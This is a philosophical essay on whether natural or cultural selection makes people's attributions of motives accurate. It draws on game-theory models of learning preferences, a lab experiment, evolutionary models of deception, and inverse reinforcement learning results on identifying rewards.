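The reliability argument can still work if people inherit folk psychology culturally rather than genetically, but it takes a different form. Communities pass on ways of talking about minds and people drop the less useful ones, so those that remain should help people get along. Moore describes languages changing this way, as speakers adopt more expressive constructions and discard weaker ones. Carruthers considers whether successful groups might have discovered folk psychology and taught it to their children, but rejects the idea because adults do so little teaching. However, the studies of mothers' conversation and of late signers indicate that children can learn a great deal from talk that isn't meant as a lesson.

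Some of Carruthers's case would survive such a discovery. He and Fodor both infer that folk psychology is true from its success, which is the same whatever its source. But Carruthers would lose his reply to the magic plant, which required beliefs to prove useful in all sorts of environments over a span much longer than human history. Ideas that depend on language have had far less time, and the Nicaraguan signers acquired a richer way of describing minds within a few decades. Carruthers also concedes that a culture can keep false beliefs about magic and witchcraft for centuries, and he can only reply that folk psychology is more central to practical life.

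Genes and ideas about minds also spread for different reasons. A gene for reading minds spreads when the people who carry it raise more children. People may adopt an idea about minds because it improves their predictions, or because it lets them excuse a friend or shame a rival. Calling the smoker an addict invites sympathy and treatment, while calling her weak-willed invites blame. Either description may spread because of these social effects, even if it doesn't help predict what she will buy tomorrow.

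Morton also raises the possibility that some attributions are "part of a social web" that adults find it hard to act against. A woman whose family keeps telling her that she wants to quit may start to say so and even try to quit. The family's prior belief would then become more accurate because she had adjusted to it, so its accuracy would not be evidence that it was correct to begin with.

Cultural variation also weakens the inference that people who cooperate successfully are reading motives accurately. The Americans and Indians in the 1984 comparison explained the same acts differently, yet both societies function. If two sets of assumptions about motives conflict and people cooperate well enough with either, their cooperation can't show which set is right. It can support only the assumptions that both sets share.

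Cultural priors can change faster than inherited ones. Cigarettes are too recent for natural selection to have adjusted people's expectations about smokers, but a community can notice within a generation that people keep buying something they are trying to give up, and invent a word for it. For new temptations, the learned part of folk psychology may therefore be more accurate than the inherited part.

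In either form, the argument also works only if better prediction was worth the time and attention it takes to learn what others want. People could spend that time and attention on something else, and theorists have used formal models to work out when the benefit is large enough to justify it.

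## When does learning other people's preferences pay?

Someone who repeatedly meets the same few situations can manage without knowing what other people want, because she can learn what works in each by trial and error. Knowing people's preferences becomes useful when new situations keep arising, because she can apply what she learned about people in earlier ones. In *The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication*, Robalino and Robson (2016) modeled this idea mathematically and worked out how much novelty is needed for that knowledge to be useful.

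They illustrate the idea with vervet monkeys. When two groups fight, a monkey on the losing side sometimes gives the alarm call for a leopard, and everyone scatters. The caller may know that the others fear leopards and be exploiting that fear. But it may also have called by accident while losing an earlier fight, escaped a beating, and done the same ever since. We can't learn which explanation is right by watching more fights. A monkey that knew what the others feared could also use the call elsewhere, for example to empty a fruit tree.

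### Two camps

In the model, many people meet at random to play short games, taking turns to choose. Suppose Ada picks one of two camps, and Ben then picks what they will both gather there. At the left camp he can choose fish or roots, and at the right camp honey or nuts. Ada knows what each food is worth to her but not what Ben likes. If she is a naive player, she considers only her own payoffs in any game that is new to her.

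When payoffs are independent random draws, Ada faces one of three equally likely cases. The table ranks the foods for her from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with her favorite labeled "fish."

| Fish (left) | Roots (left) | Honey (right) | Nuts (right) | When left is the better camp | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Always | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | Ben prefers fish to roots, or nuts to honey | 3/4 |
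| 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | Ben prefers fish to roots | 1/2 |

In the last case Ada can only guess. In the middle case she should go left, which is a mistake only if Ben would take both the roots and the honey, and the chance of that is one in four. Averaged over the three cases, the best naive rule gives the right camp in three out of four new games.

A sophisticated player watches what people in Ben's position choose. Once she has seen them take roots when they could have had fish, she knows they prefer roots, and she can use this in every later game that offers both. When she knows how Ben ranks each pair, she picks the right camp every time, even in games that nobody has played before. The naive player doesn't learn these preferences, so she has nothing to apply to new games, but she may be very good at games she already knows. Robalino and Robson even assume she plays perfectly the second time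 she meets a game, so slow learning can't explain why she loses to the sophisticated player.

### Counting games and counting pairs

New outcomes keep appearing, and each one can come up in any later game. When there are *M* outcomes, people play about $M^{\alpha}$ games before the next one appears. When α is higher, new outcomes appear more slowly and everyone gets more practice between them.

Each of the four places in the camp game can hold any outcome, so there are $M^4$ possible games. People have played at most $M^{\alpha+1}$ games by this point, because there have been at most *M* periods and none was longer than the current one. The share of possible games that a naive player can have seen is therefore at most

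$$\frac{M^{\alpha+1}}{M^4} = M^{\alpha-3},$$

which shrinks toward zero as outcomes accumulate if α is less than 3.

With α = 2 and 100 outcomes, there are 100 million possible games and people have played at most 1 million of them, so at least 99 games in 100 are new to the naive player. The sophisticated player has only 4,950 pairs of outcomes to learn, 99 of them added by the newest outcome. People play 10,000 games before the next outcome arrives, so any given pair comes up for a decision about twice. She therefore learns most of the new pairs before the next outcome and most of the rest soon afterward.

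If α were 0.5, people would play only ten games between arrivals, too few to learn 99 new pairs, and the sophisticated player would fall further behind. If α were 4, they would play 100 million games between arrivals, as many as there are possible games, and the naive player would recognize most of the games she met. Sophistication has a clear advantage only between these extremes. Robalino and Robson prove this for games with any number of stages and *A* ≥ 2 actions at each choice.

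**Theorem.** If $1 < \alpha < A^2 - 1$, then in every role except the last mover's, the share of players who use the fully sophisticated strategy tends to 1.

Fully sophisticated players learn how later movers rank the outcomes, then choose the action that is best for themselves given what the later movers will do. The theorem leaves out the last mover, who doesn't need to predict anyone. With two actions the range is 1 to 3, as in the count above.

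These bounds come from the draft that Robalino and Robson circulated in December 2014. The abstract published in the *American Economic Review* in 2016 repeats these claims word for word. Kasimatis (2015), *Papers in Economic Theory and the Biological Foundations of Economics*, a doctoral thesis containing a later version of the model, also gives the range as 1 to 3. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, their own review of this work, describe the same middle range and the same contrast between $N^4$ games and $N^2$ pairs.

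The proof that sophistication takes over assumes that whichever strategy earns most becomes more common from one round to the next. Within the range, sophisticated players eventually know nearly all the preferences they need, while any particular naive strategy goes wrong in a fixed share of the new games. In 1993, by contrast, Dale Stahl found that simple players who happen to have the right habit can survive indefinitely against cleverer ones, because in an unchanging game the habit stays right. Robalino and Robson's model keeps introducing new games, so a habit that worked before eventually fails.

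The result also holds if the extra thinking puts sophisticated players at a small disadvantage in every game. Outside the range, the same disadvantage could be enough to favor naive players. But naive players have to remember every game, while sophisticated ones need only remember pairs, so taking memory into account might favor sophistication even more. Robalino and Robson connect the theorem to the view that human intelligence grew when our ancestors left the trees for the savannah, where conditions were less familiar.

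### What the model takes for granted

Where the theorem applies, it supports the reliability argument's step from good prediction to true attributions, because sophisticated players win by learning what others prefer. But the theorem depends on assumptions about the people whose preferences are being learned, and on a thin notion of preference.

The model assumes that people act on their own preferences. A player takes any option that is better for her whatever happens afterward, so the last mover always chooses what she likes best. Robalino and Robson argue that they could derive this assumption, because selection would drive out players who acted against their own payoffs. But these payoffs are material and determine which strategies spread. The model therefore excludes anyone whose motives differ from what benefits her reproduction, or who wants one thing and does another. In this model,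 the woman at the shop door must prefer cigarettes to walking past, because she bought them. A sophisticated player would learn that ranking and correctly predict her next purchase without learning whether she is contented or reluctant.

The model also assumes that everyone in the same role has the same preferences, so Ada can apply what she learns from one Ben to the next. If people differed, she would have to work out which kind of Ben she had met, and the count would be less favorable to her. Robalino and Robson expect that sophisticated players could cope with occasional shifts in preferences, which would give them another advantage, but they don't model this.

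The sophisticated players learn only how others rank the outcomes. They don't learn how much more Ben likes roots than fish, or why, or whether he approves of his own taste. Two attributions that imply the same ranking serve them equally well. Robalino and Robson, who call these players "theory of preferences" (ToP) players, say it doesn't matter "what or whether the ToP players think, in any literal sense". The players only need to act as if they had added each observed choice to their knowledge. Robalino and Robson write that both kinds of player could be "zombies" in the philosophers' sense, beings that behave like us but have no inner life.

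This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the theorem to defend folk psychology as a theory of inner causes. Someone who sides with Dennett could take the ranking to be the desire, but someone who agrees with Fodor would still need a reason to think the state inside Ben resembles what Ada attributes to him.

The model also compares only two kinds of player. One assumes that other people choose by a stable ranking, which Robalino and Robson made true in the model, and the other doesn't think about other people's preferences at all. The model leaves out players whose assumptions about others are false but useful. The theorem therefore shows that knowing people's rankings beats ignoring them, but not that selection favors true assumptions over every false one.

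### Learning faster by assuming more

In *Applying “Theory of Mind”*, Kimbrough, Robalino and Robson (2017) simplify the model to test it on people. In their version, the first mover studies examples before playing. They compare a naive learner with two sophisticated ones. The first sophisticated learner learns the second mover's preferences pair by pair. The second also assumes that these preferences are transitive, meaning that anyone who prefers honey to nuts and nuts to roots must prefer honey to roots.

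The number of examples needed grows in proportion to $N^4$ for the naive learner, $N^2$ for the one who learns pair by pair, and *N* for the one who assumes transitivity, where *N* is the number of outcomes. If the number of outcomes doubles, the naive learner needs 16 times as many examples, the pairwise learner four times as many, and the transitive learner twice as many.

The transitive learner learns faster because it assumes more about other people, much as Baker and colleagues' subjects could identify a goal from a few steps because they expected people to take efficient routes. Assuming transitivity is harmless in this model because the second mover's preferences are transitive. Real people's choices sometimes aren't. A woman who resolves every evening to stop smoking and buys cigarettes every morning doesn't have one stable ranking, and an observer who assumes she does will guess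 wrongly about choices they haven't seen. Selection for fast learning could therefore favor people who see more order in others' preferences than there is, provided the benefit of speed outweighs the harm from the mistakes.

### The experiment

Kimbrough and colleagues recruited 174 students at Simon Fraser University in Canada for 20 sessions. Half were first movers and half were second movers for all 90 rounds. In each round the computer paired them at random and drew four outcomes from a set of seven, which allowed 105 strategically different games. Each outcome paid each role a fixed sum of money. Students saw their own sums but a question mark in place of the other person's. The instructions said that each sum a student saw always came with the same sum for the other person. First movers could therefore learn what second movers preferred by watching them choose.

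Many games were too easy to reveal anything. In some, one option was better for the first mover whatever happened next. In others, the first mover could get the right answer simply by picking the side with the higher average payoff. The researchers removed the first kind after round 15 and the second after round 30, without telling the students.

The share of correct choices dropped when the easy games disappeared, then climbed again. First movers chose correctly 92 percent of the time when they had an option that was always better, and 84 percent when the averaging rule gave the right answer. In the last 60 rounds they chose correctly 69 percent of the time when the rule gave no answer and 48 percent when it gave the wrong one, so many of them probably still relied on the rule after it had stopped working.

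To find out what the students had learned, the researchers looked at new games that a first mover could solve by combining her earlier partners' choices. She was 9 percentage points more likely to choose correctly in these games than in games she couldn't solve from what she had seen. The gain was 5 points if she had played the same game before, and about 4.5 points if solving the game also required transitivity. That last estimate has a standard error of 3.4, so the evidence for transitive reasoning is weak.

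The students also saw how all the other pairs in the room had played, but this made no detectable difference to their choices. Sophisticated players in the model use all the evidence, so the model describes these students only roughly. As it predicts, the students did carry knowledge about people's preferences from one game to another, but slowly and mostly from personal experience.

Afterward the students filled in the Autism-Spectrum Quotient, a questionnaire about social ease, attention and routine. Higher scores indicate more traits associated with autism. In games that required transitivity, low scorers (the bottom tenth) gained 13 points and high scorers (the top tenth) lost 6. In games they could solve from direct observation, low scorers gained 11 points and high scorers 8, not a significant difference. Kimbrough and colleagues take the difference in the transitivity games as evidence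 that their measure captures part of what psychologists mean by theory of mind. But low scorers also gained more from having played the same game before, 12 points against 1, and remembering a game doesn't require theory of mind, so the questionnaire may partly reflect memory or concentration. Robson and Robalino also note that critics have attributed autistic children's failures on false-belief tests to difficulties with language.

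Here, unlike in Evans and colleagues' cafe experiment, the researchers could check whether the first movers were right, because they had fixed everyone's preferences in dollars. But those preferences were only rankings of sums of money, so the experiment left out everything that makes the smoker hard to understand.

### Limits on evolved sophistication

A sophisticated player who has learned Ben's preferences might also ask what Ben thinks she wants, and what he thinks she thinks he wants. If taking more of these steps always helped, selection should have made people very good at it, but according to Robson and Robalino, people mostly manage one or two. In a 2015 experiment, Terri Kneeland arranged players in a ring so that each one's payoff depended on the next player's choice, which let her tell the levels of reasoning apart. About 6 percent of her subjects were not rational even about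 their own payoffs, and the rest were spread roughly evenly over one to four levels. Other researchers have found that the same person's depth of reasoning changes from game to game, and that the deepest reasoners in one kind of game are not always the deepest in another.

One explanation is that thinking takes effort. Erik Mohlin's 2012 model, which allows for several games and for learning, still ends with a mix of shallow and deep reasoners. Grauer and Kuzmics (2020) studied conflicts in which a player can give up a little of her payoff to find out her opponent's preferences. In equilibrium, the probability that she does so stays well away from both zero and one, however small the sacrifice. The gain from finding out would be large if nobody did it and smaller if everyone did.

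In *Theory of Mind: Did Evolution Fool Us?*, Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014) simulated agents that learn about each other as they play and that differ in how many layers of "I think that you think" they can handle. They used evolutionary game theory to work out which agents would spread, and found that selection limits the depth of reasoning even when deeper reasoning uses no extra resources. In competitive games, a deep reasoner can't fully exploit a shallow one because it must first infer from limited evidence what kind of mind it is facing. In cooperative games, shallower agents did better. When two people are trying to coordinate, one can settle on an action and let the other adapt, and extra guessing about each other's guesses can get in the way.

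These limits weaken the reliability argument less than one might expect, because they concern beliefs about beliefs, and Ada needs only one step to know that Ben prefers roots. The models that favor shallow players also mostly describe people who repeatedly face the same kind of situation, whereas Robalino and Robson's result depends on novelty. Grauer and Kuzmics's result does apply to preferences, however. It implies that even when learning an opponent's preferences takes little effort, selection can leave part of the population that doesn't learn them.

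### When Ben has something to hide

So far nobody has had a reason to mislead Ada, because Robalino and Robson's model puts a large population in each role and matches people at random. If Ben is one of thousands, his choice today doesn't change what tomorrow's partner expects, so he may as well choose what he prefers. Robalino and Robson acknowledge that with only one player in each role, he might do better by misrepresenting his preferences.

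Suppose Ada and Ben spend ten days together. The roots are worth 3 to Ben, the fish 2, and anything at the right camp 1. Ada values fish at 4, honey at 3, nuts at 2 and roots at 1, and she will go left each day unless she has seen Ben take roots. If Ben frankly takes the roots on the first day, he gets 3, but Ada never goes left again and he gets 1 on each of the other nine days, for a total of 12. If he takes the fish for nine days and the roots on the tenth, he gets 21. For those nine days Ada wrongly believes that Ben prefers fish, yet her belief predicts his behavior perfectly, and she eats better than she would have if he had been frank.

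A crowd of Bens would also gain if they all held back, since the Adas would keep coming to the left camp. But no single Ben can make this happen by holding back alone, so each takes the roots and the Bens' preferences become known.

Our ancestors probably lived more like the pair than like the crowd. They met the same neighbors for years and remembered what those neighbors had done. That makes it easier to learn about each person, but it also gives people more to gain by misleading each other. Kimbrough and colleagues' experiment was in between, with three to five second movers in a room for 90 rounds. Second movers made the best choice available to them about 90 percent of the time, with no trend over the rounds, and their explanations suggested that most of their mistakes came from confusion. But they couldn't see what the first movers wanted, so they would have struggled to work out what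 to hide.

### Mind-readers and manipulators

In *Animal Signals: Mind-Reading and Manipulation* (1984), John Krebs and Richard Dawkins describe an evolutionary contest between concealment and mind-reading, by which they mean using small clues to predict what another animal will do. A dog has to draw back its lips before it can bite, so animals that flee at the sight of bared teeth get bitten less. But once others flee from bared teeth, a dog can bare its teeth to drive them off without intending to bite. Selection then favors animals that can tell a real threat from a bluff, which in turn favors better bluffs.

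Whether signals stay informative depends on what the two animals want. If both gain when the reader interprets the sender correctly, as when members of a hunting party coordinate, Krebs and Dawkins expect signals to become quiet and take little effort, because the sender doesn't need to persuade and the reader doesn't need to be suspicious. If the sender gains at the reader's expense, they expect loud, repetitive displays, like advertising, and growing resistance from readers. A reader whose ancestors had both kinds of relationship might therefore have quite accurate assumptions about allies and poor ones about rivals.

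In his foreword to Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the biologist Robert Trivers argued that if animals deceive each other, selection will favor the ability to detect deception, which will in turn favor some self-deception. People who don't know their own motive can't give it away by hesitating or looking nervous. Trivers concluded that it is naive to expect selection to produce ever more accurate pictures of the world. In a 2011 article, William von Hippel and Trivers added that self-deceivers avoid the mental effort of lying, and that people punish honest mistakes less severely than lies.

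Experimental evidence supports part of this. In *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019), Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele gave people a difficult test and told half of them that they could earn money by convincing someone face to face that they had done well. That half became more overconfident than the others, even in beliefs they reported privately. The researchers also raised some people's confidence by giving them imprecise feedback on their results, and this made them more persuasive. The study concerned beliefs about one's own performance, so it doesn't show that people deceive themselves about their motives in the same way.

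If people are mistaken about their own motives, ordinary signs of sincerity will mislead observers. For example, a man may give generously because he enjoys being admired but believe he gives out of kindness. An observer who takes him at his word is right that he is sincere but wrong about why he gives. The mistake may not matter while people are watching him, but it will if he has a chance to help someone in secret. Asking him won't correct it, because he would give the same answer as a man who really was kind.

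### Deception that evolves with preferences

Economists who study the evolution of preferences used to assume that people could see, at least partly, what others want. In *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, Heller and Mohlin (2014) let that ability evolve too. In their model, each person has a set of preferences and a level of cleverness, and each extra level lowers their fitness. When two people of different levels meet, the cleverer one sees exactly what the other wants and can make him expect any action she chooses. People of the same level see each other's preferences clearly. Heller and Mohlin made deception this powerful to make it hard for cooperation to survive.

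Whether a population is stable depends on the game its members play. If two hunters do best by going after a deer together, and neither would gain by going off alone, a stable population consists of people at the lowest level of cleverness who simply want to hunt together. A trickster could get nothing better than a share of the deer, so the ability to trick people isn't worth the resources it takes. But if each could do better by letting the other down, as in the prisoner's dilemma, no population is stable, because some new type can always do better than the existing ones.

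The outcome is different again in rock-paper-scissors, where one person's win is always the other's loss. Heller and Mohlin find stable populations in which people of several levels of cleverness live together. The cleverer beat the less clever, but the resources their cleverness uses up cancel out their winnings. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss −1, and each level above the lowest subtracts another 0.5. Then four levels can be equally common. People at the lowest level have nothing subtracted but lose to three quarters of the population, so they average −0.75. People at the top win three quarters of their games but have 1.5 subtracted, so they also average −0.75, as do those in between. A newcomer at a fifth level would beat everybody and still average only −1. In three meetings out of four, one person is completely wrong about what the other is about to do, and selection does not correct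 this because better judgment would use up more than it won.

Everyone in this population would be better off if nobody had invested in cleverness, because they would then break even. This is what we would expect from an arms race between readers and manipulators, and it shows that a population can invest heavily in reading others without becoming accurate on average.

The results for cooperation depend on the assumption that equally clever people can see each other's preferences. When Heller and Mohlin assumed instead that they couldn't, populations could also be stable with everyone stuck in an inferior arrangement, such as hunting hares separately. The model also treats deceiving others and reading them as one skill. If the two could vary separately, a population might contain excellent readers who were poor liars, and concealment would be less successful.

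### What keeps concealment in check

People who hide a preference risk never satisfying it. Ben knew that the tenth day was the last, so he could put off the roots and still have them. Suppose instead that each day has a one-in-ten chance of being their last together. If he always takes the fish, he can expect 20 in total over an average of ten days, but he never gets the roots. If he takes the roots on the first day, he can expect their value plus 9. He therefore does better to reveal his preference on the first day if the roots are worth more than 11 to him. That threshold is lower if he gains less from Ada's mistake. When people can't be sure of a later chance, they lose less by hiding mild preferences than strong ones, so others should judge their hunger, fear or love of their children more accurately than small differences in what they like.

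Other people can also expose a pretense. Someone who sees Ben only with Ada will think he prefers fish. A neighbor who has eaten with him when Ada was away can tell her otherwise, so Ben would have to pretend in front of everyone. But gossip can mislead, since the neighbor may want Ada to think badly of Ben. The students in the experiment barely used what they saw of other pairs, so such evidence may help less than it could.

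Shared interests offer the most protection against being misled about what someone wants. A mother needs to know whether her baby is hungry, and the baby benefits if she does, though it might also gain from seeming hungrier than it is. Strangers bargaining over a price have much less reason to be open about what they want. So if selection did make people accurate readers of motives, their accuracy should vary with the relationship, and we can't assume that someone who reads her friends well reads her competitors equally well.

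The woman at the shop door has little to gain from hiding that she smokes, but she may gain from how others explain her smoking. If Trivers is right, she may come to believe what she tells her doctor about wanting to quit. In that case, we can't tell even from her sincerity whether she would still want to quit if nobody else ever knew she wanted to.

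## Can selection tell apart attributions that predict equally well?

In Robalino and Robson's model, players who learn other people's preferences predict better, and so beat players who ignore those preferences. But two people can predict equally well and still disagree about motives. Suppose one neighbor thinks a woman buys cigarettes because she wants them, and another thinks she hates them and always does what she hates. Both expect her to buy cigarettes again tomorrow, and anything she does that surprises one will surprise the other.

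### The debunking argument

A debunking argument holds that a belief loses its support because its causes would have produced it whether or not it was true. This kind of argument can be applied to the priors people use to read motives.

1. Selection favors a way of reading people only if it makes the reader more successful.
2. A reading affects the reader's success only through how he responds to the other person, and how well his response turns out depends on what that person does.
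3. Behaviorally equivalent attributions forecast the same acts in every situation.
4. So readers who hold equivalent attributions respond in the same way and do equally well.
5. So selection cannot favor the true attribution over its equivalents, and the fact that selection shaped people's priors is no evidence that those priors pick out the true one.

In symbols, let $\mu(s)$ be how often a situation $s$ comes up, $\pi(s)$ what the other person does in it, and $u$ the reader's payoff. The reader attributes the planner-reward pair $(p, R)$, forecasts the act $p(R)(s)$, and makes the response $b$ that suits the forecast. His average success is

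$$W(p,R)=\sum_s \mu(s)\;u\big(b(p(R)(s)),\,\pi(s)\big).$$

The attribution affects $W$ only through the policy $p(R)$. If $p(R) = p'(R')$, the two readers are equally successful, so selection can't favor either one, however many generations pass. If one attribution has become universal anyway, chance or a side effect must explain it. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that any reward function can be made to fit by choosing a suitable planner, so the problem arises for ordinary attributions as well as strange ones.

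The argument challenges the inference from successful prediction to truth, which Carruthers and Fodor both make. It doesn't imply that human attributions are false, and it is compatible with selection having made people good forecasters, because bad forecasters do worse. Dennett can accept most of it, since on his view there may be no further fact that an attribution could get wrong if it predicts well.

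### Paying not to smoke

The contented and the reluctant smoker both buy cigarettes, but they would behave differently in other situations. Suppose that smoking gives the reluctant smoker an immediate pleasure worth 1 and later harms worth −3, and that she gives anything in the future a fifth of its weight. At the shop, she values smoking at 1 − 0.6 = +0.4, so she buys. The evening before, both the pleasure and the harms are in the future, so she values smoking the next day at 0.2 × (1 − 3) = −0.4. If she knows that she will give in, she would accept a loss of up to 0.4 that evening to have someone stop her.

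A contented smoker might get the same pleasure and expect later harms of only −0.6, which she counts in full. Smoking is worth +0.4 to her in both the evening and the morning, so she would not pay to be without it. The table shows what happens if a neighbor offers to lock up the woman's tobacco until the next evening for 0.3.

| Reading | Smoking | Rule | Morning | Evening before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
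| Contented | 1 now, −0.6 later | Count the future in full, take the highest total | +0.4 against 0: smokes | +0.4 against −0.3: declines |
| Reluctant | 1 now, −3 later | Count the future at a fifth, take the highest total | +0.4 against 0: smokes | −0.4 against −0.3: pays |
| Reluctant, negated | −1 now, 3 later | Count the future at a fifth, take the lowest total | −0.4 against 0: smokes | +0.4 against +0.3: pays |

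A neighbor who can tell the reluctant smoker from the contented one gains 0.3 by making the offer to the reluctant one, while a neighbor who thinks all smokers are contented never makes it. Selection could therefore favor the more discerning neighbor. Cigarettes are too recent to have had this effect, but people who lived on winter stores had similar reasons to ask someone else to guard their food.

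The last two rows predict the same choice for every offer because the two reversals cancel. In the last row, paying the neighbor counts as a gain of 0.3 and smoking tomorrow as a gain of 0.4, and the woman picks the smaller gain, so she pays.

The offer also identifies only smokers who understand themselves. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes someone outside a gym who values buying a membership at −1, working out at −16, and the benefit afterward at 30. She gives half weight to rewards one step away and a third to rewards two steps away. From outside, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1. Once she has joined, the workout is worth −16 + 15 = −1. If she is resolute, she joins and exercises. If she doesn't foresee her change of mind, she joins but goes home without exercising. If she does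 foresee it, she never joins.

A reluctant smoker who doesn't foresee her own weakness expects every evening that she won't smoke tomorrow. She therefore sees no reason to pay the neighbor and declines, just as the contented smoker does. To tell them apart, the neighbor needs a different offer, such as betting each woman a small sum that she will smoke in the morning. The reluctant smoker takes the bet and loses.

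### New situations

These offers work because they put the woman in situations where the candidate attributions predict different behavior. Defenders of evolved accuracy can say that such situations keep arising in ordinary life, and that a reader whose attributions are wrong will eventually make a mistake that a better reader avoids.

Economists rely on the same advantage. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, and the tax has varied too little for anyone to learn from drivers' past behavior what a cut would do. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, researchers estimated what Danish drivers prefer and used the estimates to predict how they would respond to lower taxes on cars and higher taxes on fuel. But the researchers had to assume that drivers pursue their preferences rationally.

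Seeing an agent in only one environment leaves much about its rewards open. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the ambiguity described earlier, in which bonuses cancel along every path, extends from finite lists of situations and actions to continuous ones. It also shows that the rewards of anything the agent has no chance of doing stay open. A new environment, such as one with a harmless cigarette, can rule out some of the rival rewards.

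Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show that an observer can know what someone wants and that she is competent, yet still fail to predict what she will do in a new situation. They imagine an AI system that chooses between two treatments for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. The system wants patients to recover and knows exactly how often each treatment works in ordinary patients. It then meets patients who take another drug that holds their blood pressure at one level. They construct two models of the disease that the system might have learned, both fitting the records of ordinary patients perfectly. Under one model, the first treatment succeeds in 20 percent of the new patients and the second in 80 percent, while under the other the rates are 80 and 40 percent. An observer can't tell which treatment the system will choose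 without knowing which model it has.

The system's choices for the new patients reveal which model it uses, since those choices depend on the model. But Bellot and colleagues prove that some of its beliefs can't be inferred from its behavior, including whether it thinks its own decisions are harmful or fair. Their results hold whatever goes on inside the system, as long as a causal model can represent how it chooses.

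In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider a service that recommends films to a viewer who is still finding out what she likes. If the service assumes only that her choices improve until the average loss from bad ones disappears, it can find her best option with the crude method of assuming that she wants whatever she chose last. But no method is guaranteed to recover how much she values the other options, because for some viewer the total error will keep growing in proportion to the time spent observing her.

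The service can do better if it assumes she makes a particular kind of mistake. If her odds of choosing a film rise in a known way with how much she currently thinks she would like it, the service can infer the films' relative values from how often she chooses each one. So what it can learn about her wants depends on what it assumes about her errors. The crude method closely resembles the greedy reading, in which the woman at the shop wants exactly what she does. A neighbor who only needed to know her favorite cigarettes would gain nothing from a more accurate view.

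Knowing exactly how someone errs is not always enough either. Skalse and Abate prove that, in nearly every environment of the kind they study, a given reward function has a rival that produces the same behavior in someone who discounts the future as the gym-goer does, but different behavior in someone who discounts it consistently. So an observer who knows how the smoker discounts the future, but has watched her in only one environment, may not be able to work out what she would do without her bias. A friend who wants to help her would like to know this, but a neighbor who only wants to predict her doesn't need to while the bias lasts.

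Selection also can't distinguish between priors that disagree only about situations our ancestors never met, because $\mu(s) = 0$ for those situations in the formula for $W$. For example, our ancestors never had to predict how people behave around cheap sugar or reliable contraception. Selection therefore leaves open both the strictly equivalent attributions and any that worked in the past and would fail only now.

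### Helping, teaching and trading

Someone who helps, teaches or trades with another person seems to need an opinion about what that person wants, because his success depends on whether she gets it. A hunter who only predicts where a rival will go needs no such opinion.

People who can tell wants from mistakes gain more from teaching. When a boy ties a loose knot, his uncle has to decide whether the boy wants it loose or doesn't know how to tighten it. If he doesn't know how, showing him will change what he does, and the uncle gains a useful helper. If he wants it loose, the lesson wastes time. An uncle who thought people always want what they do would see no reason to teach them.

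Among people who would rank someone's preferences in the same order, trade can favor those who also track how strong the preferences are. Robalino and Robson's players needed to know only that Ben prefers roots to fish. If Ada wants to sell him roots, she also needs to know whether he would give two fish for them or only one.

Helping might separate kindness from personal taste. In a model by Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, each agent $i$ in a group of $n$ acts on

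$$R_i = r_i + \frac{\lambda_i}{n-1}\sum_{k\neq i} r_k,$$

where $r_i$ is what it wants for itself and $\lambda_i$ is its altruism. At $\lambda_i = 1$ the agent cares as much about the others' average reward as about its own, at 0 it ignores them, and at −1 it wants them to do badly as much as it wants to do well.

A cook who always passes the onions may enjoy passing them or may want to please her partner, and watching her with one partner may not show which. An observer who misjudges her altruism can still predict her behavior only by also misjudging someone's tastes, and the error he needs changes when her partner changes. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that if everyone works in two groups that differ enough, the observer can determine each person's altruism exactly and each person's own rewards up to a constant.

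They tested this with three simulated chefs, two of whom worked each shift. They inferred the chefs' wants from 1,000 recorded runs, then replaced one chef with an AI partner that acted on the inferred wants. On a scale where random guessing scores 1, the error in inferred altruism was 0.008 when the runs covered all three pairings and 0.076 when they covered only one. The remaining chef's results with the AI partner were also much closer to those with an ideal partner when the runs covered all three pairings, with an error of 0.025 against 0.330. A partner that copied the replaced chef's behavior instead of acting on inferred wants did worst, with an error of 0.548.

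The proof assumes that the agents act nearly optimally and know one another's wants, and that each is equally altruistic toward everyone. It also can't rule out that we have every chef's wants backwards. If we reverse them all and suppose that each chef pursues the opposite of what it wants, the altruism scores and the dishes stay the same.

Helping may not expose this reversal, because what Ada does depends on her rule for treating friends as well as on her attribution. She might give Ben honey even if she thinks he hates it. Suppose Ben takes honey whenever he can and shares his roots with people who give him honey.

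| Ada's attribution | She gives friends what they want | She gives friends what they don't want |
|---|---|---|
| Ben wants honey and pursues what he wants | Hands it over, gets roots | Keeps it from him, gets nothing |
| Ben hates honey and pursues what he hates | Keeps it from him, gets nothing | Hands it over, gets roots |

Selection favors the two combinations that bring in roots, but does not favor one over the other. It would remove the reversed attribution if Ada's ancestors already gave friends what they wanted, and the ordinary one if they had the opposite rule. Someone might object that a person with both the reversed attribution and the reversed rule just has odd names for wanting and hating. That objection concerns what makes a state a desire.

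In each of these cases, the helper's reward also comes through what other people do. The boy starts tying good knots, Ben accepts the trade, and the friend returns the favor. Equivalent attributions predict these acts equally well. So helping, teaching and trading rule out careless attributions that would be good enough for someone only watching from a distance, but they don't rule out attributions that predict exactly the same acts.

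Families are an exception, because a mother gains if her child thrives, whatever he does in return. But here selection favors knowing what is good for the child, which may not be what he wants. A sick child may not want the bitter medicine that keeps him alive, and selection would favor a mother who gave it to him even if she were wrong about what he wanted.

Researchers who study such interactions often settle for attributions that predict behavior about equally well. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) concerns a follower who responds to a leader. Watching one fixed pair of strategies can make it impossible to recover the follower's exact rewards, so the researchers look for rewards that would produce approximately the same responses. To deal successfully with Ben, Ada would likewise need only to attribute to him motives that predict approximately how he would respond.

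### What is in the head

A stronger answer is that what happens in a person's brain can make one attribution true and another false even if both predict the same behavior. In the table of smokers, both the contented and the reluctant woman add up a pleasure and a harm. If a woman's brain really does this, the claim that she wants nothing and buys by reflex is false, although it fits every purchase. The greedy reading is also incomplete, because it gives each act a reward without weighing later consequences.

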